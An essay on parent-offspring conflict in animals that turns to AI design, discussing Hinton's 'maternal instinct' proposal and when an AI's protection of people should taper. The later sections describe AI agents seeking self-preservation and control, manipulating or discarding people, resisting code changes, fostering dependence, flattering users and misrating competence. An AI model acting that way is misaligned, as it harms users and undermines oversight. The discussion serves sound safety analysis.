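Caro, West and Griffin compared bird species in a 2016 study to see whether competition and relatedness affect how honestly chicks beg. They measured honesty by how closely begging tracked need, such as hunger. Begging was less honest in species whose chicks had more siblings to compete with, whether in the same brood or in later ones. It was also less honest where the parents were unlikely to breed together again, which Caro and colleagues attributed to chicks being less related to their future siblings.

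Bebbington and Kingma (2017), in *No evidence that kin selection increases the honesty of begging signals*, accepted the result about competition but not the one about relatedness. Caro and colleagues had treated the divorce of two parents like the death of one. If one parent dies, the survivor's later offspring are the chick's half siblings, each related to it by 1/4. After a divorce, both parents produce half siblings, so there are about twice as many, and their combined relatedness to the chick equals that of one set of full siblings.

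Bebbington and Kingma retested the same 63 species using only the chance that both parents would survive to the next season. Honesty differed by 0.026 between species with a high chance and species with a low one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation between begging and need. The standard error was 0.098, so there may be no effect, but the data would also fit a moderate one of up to about 0.2. They also found that pairs likely to stay together have smaller broods, so competition alone could explain the original pattern. The clearest influence on honesty in birds is the number of rivals, which fits poorly with Trivers's theory because that theory depends on relatedness.

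### How begging can move the parent's optimum

The best amount for the parent to give is fixed in the models so far, but repeated begging can raise it. Maestripieri (2002), in *Parent–Offspring Conflict in Primates*, explains that if distress calls use up an infant's energy, extra food becomes more valuable to it, and its mother gains by giving more. In the chick example, a parent does best to give 1 unit to a chick with a need of 1. If a bout of begging raises the need to 1.2, the parent's best amount rises to 1.44. The parent would have been better off if the chick had never begged, but once it has, refusing the extra food would leave the parent worse off still.

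A parent may also overfeed to prevent begging. In 1996 the biologist Rufus Johnstone proposed that when parent and chick interact over a long period, a drop in later demands can make up for the extra care. Giving 1.44 units to a chick that needs 1 leaves the parent 0.04 units worse off than giving the best amount. If the extra food keeps the chick quiet, and begging would have left the chick 0.1 worse off, the parent does better overall. A single feed can therefore look too generous even when the parent is doing its best over the whole season.

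### Who controls feeding in burying beetles

The two kinds of model share so many predictions that some researchers have instead tested the models' assumptions about control. Burying beetles suit this work because their larvae, which are raised on the buried carcass of a small animal, can feed from it themselves but also beg for food that their parents regurgitate.

Andrews and Smiseth (2013), in *Differentiating among alternative models for the resolution of parent-offspring conflict*, put older and younger larvae together with either a live mother or a dead one. If pushing among the larvae decided which of them got fed, the older ones should have reached her mouth more often in both cases. They did so only when she was alive, so her behaviour must have contributed to their advantage. In a second experiment, parents received 60 newly hatched larvae and ate some of them. They ate begging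 larvae more often than they would have if they had ignored the larvae's behaviour, so begging is dangerous as well as useful. Both results support the assumptions of honest signalling.

*Resource allocation is determined by both parents and offspring* (Mäenpää and Smiseth, 2020) gave a less clear answer about how the amount of feeding changes as larvae grow. Begging and feeding normally peak about 24 hours after hatching, and feeding stops at about 72 hours. Mäenpää and Smiseth gave each mother a new foster brood every day. In some groups, the larvae were the same age at each observation, while the time since the mother's own eggs had hatched kept increasing. If the mother followed only her own schedule, her feeding would rise and then fall as usual. If the larvae had full control, she would keep feeding at the level for their age. The feeding matched neither pattern, and they concluded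 that mothers and larvae share control.

Sahm, Prang and Steiger (2022), in *Parent–offspring conflict and its outcome under uni-and biparental care*, studied a more drastic decision, in which a mother with a small brood can give up on it and lay more eggs on the same carcass. She often closes the hole in which the first larvae feed, which preserves the meat but stops her from feeding them. Sahm and colleagues gave 544 females between 0 and 10 larvae each, and 236 of the females laid again. In 145 of those cases the mother closed the hole, and in 37 cases the whole first brood died. Mothers that laid again raised more young in total, so the second clutch benefited them even though it harmed the larvae they already had.

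Yet one larva was enough to stop more than half of the single mothers from laying again. Those that stayed with their one larva raised fewer young than mothers that were given none and could start over. When the father was present, it took five larvae to have the same effect. Sahm and colleagues suggest that larvae may give off a chemical that suppresses egg production, and that a mother who shares the feeding with a male has less contact with the larvae, but nobody has identified such a chemical.

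Maestripieri cites an argument by the biologists Douglas Mock and Scott Forbes that only a result in favour of the young clearly reveals a conflict, because parents are so much more powerful that they would be expected to win by default. Even so, the beetle mothers may not have been losing. A tiny brood might mean that a female is short of sperm or that something nearby is eating eggs, in which case a second clutch would do badly too. A shortage of sperm would also explain why females with a male present were more willing to try again. The researchers counted only the young from one carcass, so they could have missed harm to later broods, though mothers that laid again did not lose more weight than the others.

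These experiments are compatible because they concern different decisions. The mother influences which larva eats, mother and larvae both influence how much the larvae are fed, and larvae may have the most influence over whether she starts another brood. The question of which side controls care in a species is probably too broad.

The evidence from birds is also mixed. *Coadaptation of Offspring Begging and Parental Provisioning* describes a chick-swapping experiment in which parents appeared to control the supply of food, and the chicks suffered when their begging didn't match what their foster parents were used to. Mothers with more demanding foster chicks laid just as many eggs afterwards, whereas in an earlier experiment with canaries, such mothers laid fewer eggs the next year.

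### When songbirds leave the nest

A songbird's nest protects the chicks and keeps them where their parents can feed them. Chicks lose that protection when they fledge, or leave the nest, although their parents usually keep feeding them for a while. In *Parental benefits and offspring costs reflect parent-offspring conflict* (2020), Jones, Brawn and colleagues used eight studies from the continental United States to compare survival before and after fledging in 18 species. In 12 of the species, the young moved from a comparatively safe nest into greater danger. Early fledging reduced each young bird's survival by 13.6% on average, but it raised the parents' chance of rearing at least one to independence by 14.0%.

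Parents can gain while each chick loses because a predator that finds a nest usually eats every chick in it. Suppose that four nestlings have a 70% chance of avoiding discovery. Each then has a 70% chance of surviving, and so does the brood. Now suppose that they scatter, and each survives with a probability of 60%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is

$$1 - 0.4^4 \approx 97\%$$

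Each chick's chance of surviving is 10 percentage points lower, but the parents' chance of rearing at least one is 27 points higher. The gain for real parents varied with the risk in the nest and the size of the brood, and fledging age tended to differ between species whose parents had more to gain and those whose parents had less.

In *Age and performance at fledging are a cause and consequence*, Martin, Tobalske and colleagues (2018) tested whether a particular chick would do better by staying, which a comparison of species can't show. They studied gray-headed juncos, which nest on the ground and leave at about 11 days old, when their wings are about 60% of adult size and they can fly less than half a metre. They built enclosures two metres wide around some nests, open at the top so the parents could bring food. The chicks left the nest as usual, but the enclosures kept them nearby and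 away from predators for another three days.

By then the chicks weighed about the same as ordinary fledglings, but their wings were longer and they could fly up to 30 metres. Far fewer of them died in the week after release than ordinary juncos in the week after fledging. The result was similar in all three years of the experiment, despite very different weather. Three more days of growth clearly help a junco, but the enclosure also kept predators out, so the experiment doesn't show that a chick would gain from three more days in an unprotected nest.

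Martin and colleagues compared daily death rates in eight species. A chick should stay until life outside is no more dangerous than life in the nest. Fledglings died at a somewhat higher daily rate than nestlings, so the chicks were leaving slightly earlier than was best for them. Their parents would have done better if the chicks had left even sooner, because the daily risk of losing the entire brood was lower outside the nest. Among juncos, predators took the entire brood from 38% of nests, while only 9% of broods lost every member after fledging.

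Martin and colleagues call this a compromise. Parents can hold food away from the nest to draw the chicks out, and the chicks can beg to be fed where they are. Jones and colleagues put more weight on manipulation by the parents. In both accounts, chicks leave before the age that would suit them best, and survival figures alone can't show how much parents and chicks each influence the decision.

A larger problem with the 14.0% figure is that it concerns rearing at least one chick, which is different from rearing as many as possible. In the example with four nestlings, scattering lowers the average number of survivors from 2.8 to 2.4, so parents would lose descendants on average unless an early departure also saved them something. In the University of Illinois' *Songbird parents evict young for their own benefit*, Todd Jones suggests that the young also gain later, when they evict their own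 chicks. This resembles Alexander's genetic argument, and Dawkins's reply applies to it too.

Savings to the parents are a better candidate, and some experimental evidence supports them. In a study summarised on the blog of the BOU, a British ornithological society, Juan Moreno gave live mealworms to pairs of pied flycatchers from nest building until the first egg hatched. None of this food went to the chicks. These parents' chicks grew no faster than others but stayed in the nest longer, which suggests that parents in better condition can care for their young for longer. The study had only 24 nests, about half of them with extra food. *Providing longer post-fledging periods increases offspring survival* found that longer care after fledging helped the young but reduced the parents' later reproduction.

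Extra food can delay departure or bring it forward. In *Raising young with limited resources*, Freeman, Norris and colleagues (2020) gave Canada jays extra food during the nestling period, and the chicks were in better condition and left sooner. Food can make parents more willing to continue care and chicks ready to leave earlier, so its effect on timing may depend on whether the parents or the chicks benefit more.

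### When to nurse, as well as whether

Weaning looks like a fight in many mammal species, but not in all. A mother in conflict with her young might show signs of stress and try to get away from them. Cox and Hager (2016), in *Mothers Do Not Show Increased Offspring Avoidance and Elevated Corticosterone Levels*, tested this in rats by housing some mothers in cages with an upper level that their pups could rarely reach. They measured the stress hormone corticosterone in the mothers' droppings and recorded how often pups followed their mother or tried to suckle.

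Pups in the two-level cages solicited more as weaning went on, but their mothers didn't go to the upper level more often. In both kinds of cage, the mothers' hormone levels were lower during weaning than before it. In families where pups solicited more, mothers nursed less. Mothers might be resisting demanding pups, or pups that get less milk might solicit more because they are hungry. Laboratory rats also have unlimited food, which makes it easier for mothers to produce milk and gives pups something else to eat. The study is good evidence that weaning need not distress a mother. It is weaker evidence that mothers and pups have the same interests, because a mother can refuse to nurse without being distressed.

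In 1980, the primatologist Jeanne Altmann had already questioned whether visible conflict at weaning is about the amount of care. She found that until about four months of age, yellow baboon infants were more likely to be on their mothers when the mothers were travelling than when they were resting. The pattern then reversed, which was also when mothers began to reject their infants. Time on the nipple had fallen quickly during the first four months without any rejection, and it fell no faster once rejections started.

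Altmann proposed that a mother who pushes her infant away is teaching it when to nurse. Nursing gets in her way while she is eating or walking but is little trouble while she rests. The infant protests at first, then learns that it gets more milk by waiting. This became known as the timing hypothesis.

Louise Barrett and colleagues later found support for it in gelada monkeys. Mothers rejected their infants most often while feeding, and infants kept nursing while their mothers rested or socialised. Maestripieri accepts those observations but doubts that they explain the conflict. Mothers supposedly rejected infants because clinging to the belly interferes with feeding, but infants had stopped clinging there by the fifth month, and rejections peaked in the sixth and ninth.

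Maestripieri also argues that a dispute over timing is compatible with Trivers's theory. Suppose that a feed benefits the infant by 1 unit, and harms the mother's future young by 1.5 units if she is foraging but only 0.8 if she is resting. Mother and infant disagree about feeding while she forages but agree about feeding while she rests, so moving the feed to a rest period settles that dispute without either giving way. As the infant gets older, even a feed during rest may do more harm than good, and rescheduling then no longer helps.

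Other observations suggest that primates do fight over the amount of care. Rhesus macaque mothers that reject their infants more are more likely to conceive in the next mating season, so nursing tends to mean fewer future siblings. In nine mother-infant pairs that Maestripieri observed, infants initiated contact far more often than their mothers did, and only 58% of rejections kept an infant away for more than a minute. Rejection also tends to make an infant cling more for the first few days, but leads to less contact over the following months.

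The timing hypothesis probably explains some of these squabbles. But if baboon infants only have to learn to wait until their mother sits down, it is harder to explain why they cry loudly for weeks, even though noise attracts predators.

### The cues that carers follow

Maestripieri describes a study of stump-tailed macaques in which mothers responded to every distress call when their infants were two to three weeks old. By the eighth week they responded to 36.9% of calls, and the infants were calling more often. Mothers also took longer to retrieve older infants. This fits Trivers's expectation that a mother gives an older infant less in response to the same cry.

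An infant's age and how often it calls may both help its mother judge whether it needs her. Calling can attract predators, and a young infant is less able to escape, so it has more reason to call only when it needs to. Calling becomes less risky as the infant grows, so each call is weaker evidence of need.

Marc Hauser's study of wild vervet monkeys suggests that rules like these can fail. Infants called rarely at first and usually got carried or nursed when they did. Between weeks 8 and 10 they called much more and succeeded less. The infants that survived then called less and began to succeed again, as if their mothers had started to trust their calls again. Infants that died within the year had kept calling more and more, with little effect. Their mothers may have ignored real need or had too little food to respond, but the observations can't distinguish between these explanations.

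Parent birds also change how they respond to their young. *Begging and parental allocation in fledgling dippers* describes two ways a parent can cut back while its young continue to beg. It can take longer to return with food, or it can pay less attention to differences in how hard they beg. In *Factors affecting fledglings survival in urban population of European blackbirds in Szczecin*, most pairs instead stopped caring for their first brood as soon as the second one hatched. The first brood survived about as well as fledglings whose parents had no second brood, so the second brood may hatch when most of the first can manage on their own.

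A carer that follows cues can be deceived. *Communication between Parents and Offspring* gives the example of the European cuckoo, whose chick ejects the other chicks from a reed warbler's nest and then gets the warblers to feed it, even when it is twice their size. The warblers respond to signs that normally come from their own young, even when the signs come from something else.

Meerkats use a cue to adjust the kind of help they give as well as the amount. Young meerkats have to learn to handle dangerous prey, including scorpions. Alex Thornton and Katherine McAuliffe, in *Teaching in Wild Meerkats* (2006), found that older group members give the youngest pups dead or disabled prey, such as a scorpion without its sting, and bring them more live, intact prey as they grow up. In an experiment, pups that had practised with live, stingless scorpions handled such scorpions better than pups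 that had received dead ones.

Thornton and McAuliffe tested whether meerkat helpers choose prey to match each pup's skill or respond to its begging calls, which change with age. Helpers brought more live prey when the researchers played recordings of older pups' calls to groups with young pups, and more dead prey when they played young pups' calls to groups with older ones. The pups' abilities had not changed, so the helpers were responding to the calls.

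This works well in the wild because pups' calls change at about the same age as their skills improve. Helpers don't need to test each pup, and most pups get prey of roughly the right difficulty. But a pup that learned unusually slowly would get prey too hard for it if its voice matured at the normal rate.

### When care does not end

Greenland white-fronted geese can stay with their parents for years after they are able to fly and feed themselves. *Should I stay or should I go?* used the life histories of 656 geese to model how the age at which birds left their families affected their fitness. Leaving parents and siblings at one or two years old lowered fitness, while leaving at six or older generally raised it, although few birds had stayed that long. The benefit of staying declined with age, much as it does for a calf that has learned to graze.

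Caring for a son can reduce a killer whale mother's reproduction throughout his life. Michael Weiss and colleagues, in *Costly Lifetime Maternal Investment in Killer Whales* (2023), analysed about four decades of records from the southern resident population in the north-eastern Pacific. Each surviving weaned son was associated with roughly a halving of his mother's yearly chance of producing a calf that survived. The effect did not shrink as sons grew older, and neither the lasting strain of nursing them nor the make-up of the group explained it.

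Killer whale mothers share fish with their adult sons, which probably explains part of why mothers with sons have fewer calves. The usual explanation for the sharing is that a son mates with females from other groups, which then raise his calves, so his mother can gain many grandcalves that her own group doesn't have to feed. If so, the benefit of keeping him alive could remain high for decades after he is grown. The evidence is a correlation in one small, endangered population, and nobody has shown that the extra grandcalves make up for the calves the mother doesn't have. But it counts against the idea that parents always withdraw care as their young mature. In Trivers's theory, growing up brings the end of care closer only if it makes care less valuable or more of a burden on the parent.

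Each way of settling the disagreement leaves somebody with a cost:

| How it is settled | Example | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| One side has more control | Songbird parents draw chicks out of the nest, or a beetle larva keeps its mother from laying again | Fledglings that die early, or a mother that raises fewer young |
| Costly signals | Beetle larvae risk being eaten when they beg | The young that beg, and parents that lose some of them |
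| Scheduling | Baboon infants learn to nurse while their mothers rest | The infant, which has to wait |
| Age cues | Macaque mothers answer fewer calls from older infants, and meerkat helpers bring livelier prey to pups with older voices | Any infant whose need or skill is unusual for its age |
| No withdrawal | Killer whale mothers support adult sons | The mother, which has fewer calves |

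## Choosing which kinds of protection should taper in an AI

In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that developers should build "maternal instincts" into advanced AI. This has become the best-known proposal for modelling AI on parental care. Hinton's AI would apparently keep providing that care indefinitely, whereas mothers eventually stop providing most of it.

### Hinton's AI mothers

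Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton expects any smart AI agent to develop two subgoals, staying in existence and getting more control. AI companies hope to keep such systems submissive. Hinton thinks this will fail once the systems are much smarter than people, because they could then manage people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. If an AI will be able to take control, the remaining hope is that it won't want to. Hinton knows of only one case where a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, which is a baby and its mother. He admitted that he didn't know how to build a maternal instinct into an AI.

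*Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), an interview published in December 2025, gives a fuller version of the argument. An AI might be able to rewrite its own code and stop caring about people, but Hinton thinks it wouldn't want to. He argues that most mothers would refuse to switch off their maternal instincts because they know the baby would suffer, and that an AI that cared about people would refuse for the same reason. If one AI mother did turn against people, he would rely on the others to restrain it.

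*KI als Mutter* (Magdaleno, 2026) reports that Hinton was still recommending a mother over an obedient assistant as a model for AI in Tenerife in October 2026. But he doesn't think anyone has built one. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that present systems mainly aim to achieve whatever goal people give them. He also supports outside controls. In October 2026, he and hundreds of other scientists signed a letter asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack, according to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026).

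Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called Hinton's proposal a simplified version of his own "objective-driven AI", according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. In LeCun's design, an AI can act only to achieve specific goals, within built-in guardrails. These include empathy and subservience to humans, along with simple rules such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. The two ideas differ more than LeCun suggests, because Hinton expects subservience to fail.

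The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that human maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers don't have. Boran (2026) relays this objection in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles* and concludes that a machine can at best simulate caring, and that simulated caring doesn't guarantee how the machine will behave when incentives change. The missing chemistry matters less if caring only means giving weight to a person's welfare. The point about incentives is harder to answer because it applies to any behaviour produced by training.

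Other critics doubt that a mother is the right model. The LessWrong post *Recreating the caring drive* proposes training AI agents to look after weaker "baby" agents and then studying how the caring works. A commenter asks why the model isn't someone helping a good friend, arguing that the instincts behind infant care, such as wanting the baby to smile, are fairly simple and wouldn't generalise well to a superintelligent AI. The commenter adds that parents learn much of the rest from their culture. The post's author replies that people often cooperate with their peers because it benefits them, and a superintelligent AI might have nothing to gain from people. The author also counts everything parents do until a child is about 25 as care, including decisions that make the child cry now so that it will be happier later.

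### A baby that never grows up

That reply at least includes growing up, which Hinton's account mostly leaves out. He comes closest when he tells Zhao that a mother whose disabled child will never be as smart as she is still wants the child to do as well as it can. This comparison allows people to develop but assumes they will always be dependent. Hinton may be right that people will never match a superintelligent AI, but a grown child can leave home once it can manage its own life, even if it is less clever than its mother.

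Boran quotes Hinton's reason for preferring an AI mother to an AI assistant: "you can't fire your mother". An adult can still move out and stop answering their mother's calls, but people in the future Hinton describes might not have that option.

A baby's control over its mother is also limited and temporary. A baby can get fed by crying, but it can't decide where the family lives, and macaque mothers answer fewer of an infant's calls as it gets older. If an AI copied real mothers closely, people would lose influence over it as they became more capable, possibly without gaining any independence.

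The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li rejected the mother framing at the same conference. Egan reports that she called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. A parent could have that aim too. The forum post *What are good analogies for the relationship humanity should have* describes a superintelligent parent that lets people make small mistakes in a protected setting, removes support as their competence grows, and leaves humanity with more agency as civilisation matures. The post presents this as an attitude to hope for in an AI but doesn't explain what would make the AI withdraw its support.

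### What an AI's care costs

Animal parents stop caring for their young partly because they have others to raise. Evolution selects against parents that care too much for one offspring as well as those that care too little, so parents have evolved ways to switch care off. *Recreating the caring drive* predicts that training would never produce such a switch in an AI agent that could only ever have one baby.

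An assistant like Dana's is in a very different position because it serves millions of people at once. Applying Trivers's theory to it requires a substitute for each of his terms, and none of the substitutes fits perfectly.

| Term in Trivers's theory | Nearest equivalent for an AI assistant | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | The AI and its developer together | A mother both decides to nurse and pays for it, while an AI helps and its developer pays |
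| Young | The principal | An adult can pay for care, refuse it or change supplier |
| Benefit, $B$ | How much better the person does with the help | Benefit and cost have no common unit such as surviving offspring |
| Cost to siblings, $C$ | Computing, worse service for other users and harm to third parties | More money can buy more computing, and the developer may profit from supplying it |
| Relatedness, $r$ | How much of the cost the person takes into account | It depends on prices and on the person's values, so it has no fixed value |
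| Begging | Requests and complaints | Typing a request takes almost no effort |
| Natural selection | Training, and competition between developers | People choose what to train for |

Computing is the most obvious cost. A single answer costs little, but all the answers together cost an enormous amount. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, reports that Anthropic has yet to make a net profit and has committed about $1 trillion to infrastructure. When computing is scarce, a long job for Dana can also slow the service for someone else. This is the closest parallel here to one child getting milk that a sibling then can't have. Harm to third parties, by contrast, depends on what Dana asks for rather than how much.

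The price that Dana pays has a role similar to relatedness. Let $B$ be what another month of budgeting help is worth to her, $C$ what it costs to supply, and $p$ what she pays for it. A calf does best to keep nursing while $B > rC$, and Dana does best to keep the help while

$$B > p$$

If budgeting is part of a flat subscription, the extra help is free to her, so $p = 0$ and she gains by continuing as long as the help is worth anything to her. She ignores the cost, as a calf would if it were unrelated to its mother's later young. If she pays what the help costs, then $p = C$ and she stops where a mother would. If the price is higher than the cost, she stops sooner than a mother would, whereas a calf never would.

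A mother benefits when her calf survives, so she does best to keep helping it while $B > C$. But a developer that charges monthly for help makes $p - C$ each month, so it gains by continuing whenever the price exceeds the cost, even if the help is worth very little to Dana.

### Whether developers gain from late withdrawal

This suggests that, while a parent gains by ending care before the young would choose to, a developer gains by continuing it after the person would be better off without it.

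But Dana can stop paying, and if she judges the help's value correctly, she will do so when it is worth less than its price. The developer therefore gains from withdrawing the help late only if she overestimates its value or never learns to do without it. The second possibility is more worrying because nobody has to deceive her. If she can't budget, the help stays valuable and she is right to renew it every month.

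Suppose the developer charges $10 a month for budgeting and spends $2 of that on computing. The developer makes $672 if the assistant does her budget for seven years, but $96 if it teaches her to budget during the first year and she then drops the service.

Under a flat subscription, however, a developer can earn more by teaching a user to do a task than by having the assistant keep doing it. Suppose Dana pays $20 a month for everything, budgeting uses $2 of computing, and her other requests use $6. The developer makes $12 a month while the assistant does her budget and $14 a month once she does it herself. Teaching her is therefore more profitable on average as long as the chance that it leads her to cancel the whole subscription is below one in seven. If advertising funds the assistant, the time she spends with it brings in money, so withdrawing help late is profitable again.

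The evidence about what developers do is mostly indirect. In *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2026), Hinton says that short-term profits drive research for the owners of AI companies. He used to work at Google, but his opinion is general and isn't about when products withdraw help. A more specific case came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. The episode shows that training an assistant to please people can make it worse for them, and that a developer may reverse such a change when enough people complain. Dependence would probably cause fewer complaints than flattery, since it develops slowly and each answer is useful.

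Users may not correct the problem by leaving, either. Buntz (2026), in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*, cites RAND surveys in which the share of students using AI for homework rose from 48% to 62% between May and December 2025. Over the same period, the share who thought that greater use harms critical thinking reached 67%. Because 62% and 67% add up to more than 100%, some students must be using AI for homework even though they think greater use harms critical thinking.

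On the other side, OpenAI has committed to putting user benefit ahead of revenue, and because computing is expensive, any developer that charges a flat fee has a reason to prefer users who need less help. But a commitment doesn't show how a company behaves in practice. A better test would compare assistants that charge per use with assistants that charge a flat fee, and check which of them teach people to do more for themselves. Until someone does this, the safest conclusion is that the direction of the incentive depends on how the developer makes its money.

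### Which kinds of protection should fall

An AI's concern for people's welfare should not fall as they become more competent. Suppose an AI could gain 15 units of value by doing something that would harm Dana by 100 units. If it gives her welfare a weight of 1, it won't do it. If it has cut that weight to 0.1 because she can look after herself, her loss counts as only 10 and it goes ahead. Her competence gave the AI no new reason to harm her. It goes ahead only because the taper weakened its reason not to.

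Capable people are also the most able to get in an AI's way. Hinton told Kennedy that a superintelligent AI could easily get rid of people if it saw them as an obstacle to its goals. An AI whose concern for people tapered as they became more capable would therefore protect them least when a conflict with it was most likely.

The same danger arises if helplessness triggers an AI's concern. LeCun points out that evolution gave humans parental instincts, and that as a side effect they also nurture helpless or cute animals of other species, including some they might otherwise eat. An AI with such an instinct might care less about people who no longer seemed helpless, or might prefer to keep people helpless.

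Trivers's theory gives some support to keeping concern constant. The closest thing to concern in the theory is relatedness, and a mother's relatedness to her calf never changes. She stops nursing because $B$ falls and $C$ rises. In the same way, an AI that always gave Dana's welfare full weight would still help her less over time, because someone who can budget gains less from budgeting help. A designer can therefore make help taper without reducing the AI's concern.

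Permanent concern from a very powerful AI could still be dangerous. *Will AI treat us as its "parents"?*, from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, warns that an AI could care deeply about people in a way that ignores their subjective experience. It might keep them alive against their will, or stop them reproducing and give the last generation a modestly comfortable environment. This is a strong objection to relying on concern alone. But caring less wouldn't solve the problem, because an AI with a distorted idea of welfare would keep that idea and have less reason to hold back. A better safeguard is to limit the AI's authority to override people out of concern.

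As people become more capable, the protection an AI should reduce most is overriding their choices. Experienced people make fewer uninformed choices about familiar matters, so the case for soft paternalism over Dana's spending disappears as she learns to budget, except in unusual cases, such as when a fraudster rushes her into a transfer. Competence matters less for hard paternalism, because if Dana understood a risk and freely accepted it, the choice was hers even before she learned to budget.

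Warnings should become more selective as people become more capable. Competence makes warnings about familiar risks less useful, but it has little effect on the value of warnings about things a person couldn't have known. Suppose that missing a bill costs Dana $30 and that she values the attention a reminder takes at about $1. At nineteen she forgets half her bills, so a reminder saves her $15 on average. At twenty-six she forgets one in fifty, so a reminder saves her 60 cents on average and isn't worth sending. But if there is even a 1% chance that she has missed something that would cost her the whole $20,000, a warning about the shares is worth $200.

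The case for reducing help is the weakest of these, because a competent person may still want it. A director who can type may have an assistant, and the assistant shouldn't refuse to type for her just because she can do it herself. Dana at twenty-six may want the AI to pay her bills so that she can think about something else, and by then she is in a good position to decide that. The AI should taper the help she didn't ask for, such as rearranging her budget on its own initiative. It should reduce the help she requests only for a reason other than her competence, such as her own wish to learn.

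### Protecting a person and protecting others

All of this concerns protecting Dana from her own mistakes. When an assistant protects other people from her, her greater competence can call for more protection.

At nineteen, Dana couldn't have set up a convincing fake investment fund. At twenty-six, with years of experience and a much better assistant, she might be able to. Nothing suggests she wants to, and competence doesn't make people dishonest. But if she asked the assistant to help her deceive investors, it would have more reason to refuse than when she was nineteen, because she would be more likely to succeed.

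How strong the reason is to refuse help with a fraud depends on how much expected harm the assistant's help would add. Suppose a fake fund would take $100,000 from its victims if it worked. A novice has a 1% chance of succeeding alone and 10% with help, so helping adds $9,000 to the expected loss. An expert has a 50% chance alone and 55% with help, so helping adds $5,000. The expert is more dangerous, but refusing the expert prevents less harm. If the expert could attempt a $1 million fraud instead, the same increase of 5 percentage points would add $50,000, and refusing the expert would prevent more harm.

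Competence also makes some harm to others less likely. A practised driver hits fewer pedestrians than a learner, so an assistant in a car could reasonably intervene less as the driver improves, whether the intervention protects the driver or pedestrians. But skill makes deliberate harm easier and potentially larger, so a designer needs to know whether a safeguard is meant to prevent accidents or deliberate harm.

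The distinction is open to abuse, because almost every private choice affects someone else. If Dana loses her savings, her parents might end up supporting her, and an assistant could cite this as its reason for blocking the share purchase. Protecting others would then become a way around the limits on paternalism. One possible rule is that an assistant can block a choice to protect others only if the harm is serious and falls on people who haven't agreed to the risk. This would rule out citing Dana's parents, who can decide whether to support her, but would still cover victims of fraud, who have no such choice.

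### An AI nanny for humanity

In practice, protecting humanity from itself mostly means protecting some people from others, because humanity doesn't make choices as one person does. The phrase sounds like paternalism, so the two kinds of protection are easy to confuse for humanity as a whole.

Technology is making that kind of protection more important. Buntz reports that Hinton described research on a new type of computer worm at a conference in August 2026. A conventional worm looks for the same security flaw everywhere, while this one uses language models to find new flaws as it spreads. Such tools let one person harm far more people than before. Humanity's growing capability is therefore a reason to interfere less in people's decisions about their own lives, but it may also be a reason to control more strictly what they can do to each other.

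In 2012, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested that humanity might build a global "AI nanny" to delay far more powerful AI until people understood it better. The nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than humans and have access to worldwide surveillance and large numbers of robots. Its goals would include abolishing disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and preventing technologies that threatened its ability to do so. It would avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them, and hand over control of the world within 200 years.

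The proposal combines both kinds of protection. Stopping someone from releasing a dangerous technology protects others, and a nanny with surveillance might do it well. Managing everyone's health and supplies is mostly help, and people might welcome it, but they would lose much of the practice they need to manage those things themselves. Under the majority rule, a person with an eccentric but harmless plan would have little defence if most people wanted the nanny to stop it.

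Unlike Hinton's AI mother, Goertzel's AI nanny has a date for ending its control. But the date doesn't depend on how competent people have become, and the nanny would hand over control to a more intelligent AI rather than to people. It might also block technologies that people would need in order to manage without it, since those technologies could threaten its other goals.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation, raised the more basic objection that making a nanny safe might require solving most of the problems involved in making a fully friendly AI. If so, a nanny would give people little extra time, because they would have to finish most of the difficult work before switching it on. A weaker nanny that only watched for a few specific dangers would avoid part of this objection and also leave people more to do for themselves.

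### What a taper rule rewards

Any rule that reduces care as competence rises gives the carer a reason to influence how competent the person is, or appears to be.

Suppose that the assistant decides how many months, $T$, to go on doing Dana's budget, and that stopping at $T^*$ would be best for her. Let $w$ be the value the assistant places on each month of caring for its own sake, and $c$ the cost to it of providing that month. Let $\lambda$ be how strongly it cares about getting the timing right for her. It then chooses $T$ to maximise

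$$(w - c)T - \frac{\lambda}{2}(T - T^*)^2$$

and the best choice is

$$T = T^* + \frac{w - c}{\lambda}$$

If $w - c$ is 3 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the assistant stops six months too late. If the burden of caring outweighs the value it places on caring, so that $w - c$ is $-3$, it stops six months too early. Raising $\lambda$ to 3 reduces either error to one month. An assistant that cared less about Dana as she became more competent would therefore also time its withdrawal worse, which is another reason not to taper concern.

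An AI with Hinton's maternal instincts could easily have a high $w$. He told Zhao that a mother gets lots of rewards for being nice to her baby. An AI rewarded for being nice, rather than for how the people it cares for turn out, might want them to keep needing it. Hinton's argument that a caring AI wouldn't rewrite its own code then weakens his case. If the AI valued the act of caring, it would resist losing that value as firmly as it would resist losing its concern for people, even after they had outgrown the care.

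Such an assistant could keep rating Dana as a beginner, but it could also avoid lying and instead explain budgeting badly or finish each task before she had time to try it. She would then really be less competent, so $T^*$ itself would move later and an accurate test would show that she still needed help. Checking the assistant's ratings would catch the false assessment but not the poor teaching.

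An assistant with an incentive to provide less care could make the opposite mistakes. It might test Dana in a month with no unexpected bills, declare her competent, and leave her to handle a difficult one alone. It might also define budgeting so narrowly that she passes. If Dana pays a flat subscription, the developer saves money every time the assistant stops helping too early, and she might take it as a compliment.

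Kleiman-Weiner's model reduces the first problem by judging the carer on how well the person later does alone. An assistant trained that way gains nothing from keeping Dana dependent. But whoever measures her later performance can still choose an easy test, or stop measuring before problems appear. A designer can limit this by having someone who neither profits from her dependence nor pays for her care assess her, and by comparing her rate of learning with that of similar people who have other teachers.

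## Judging how competent a person is

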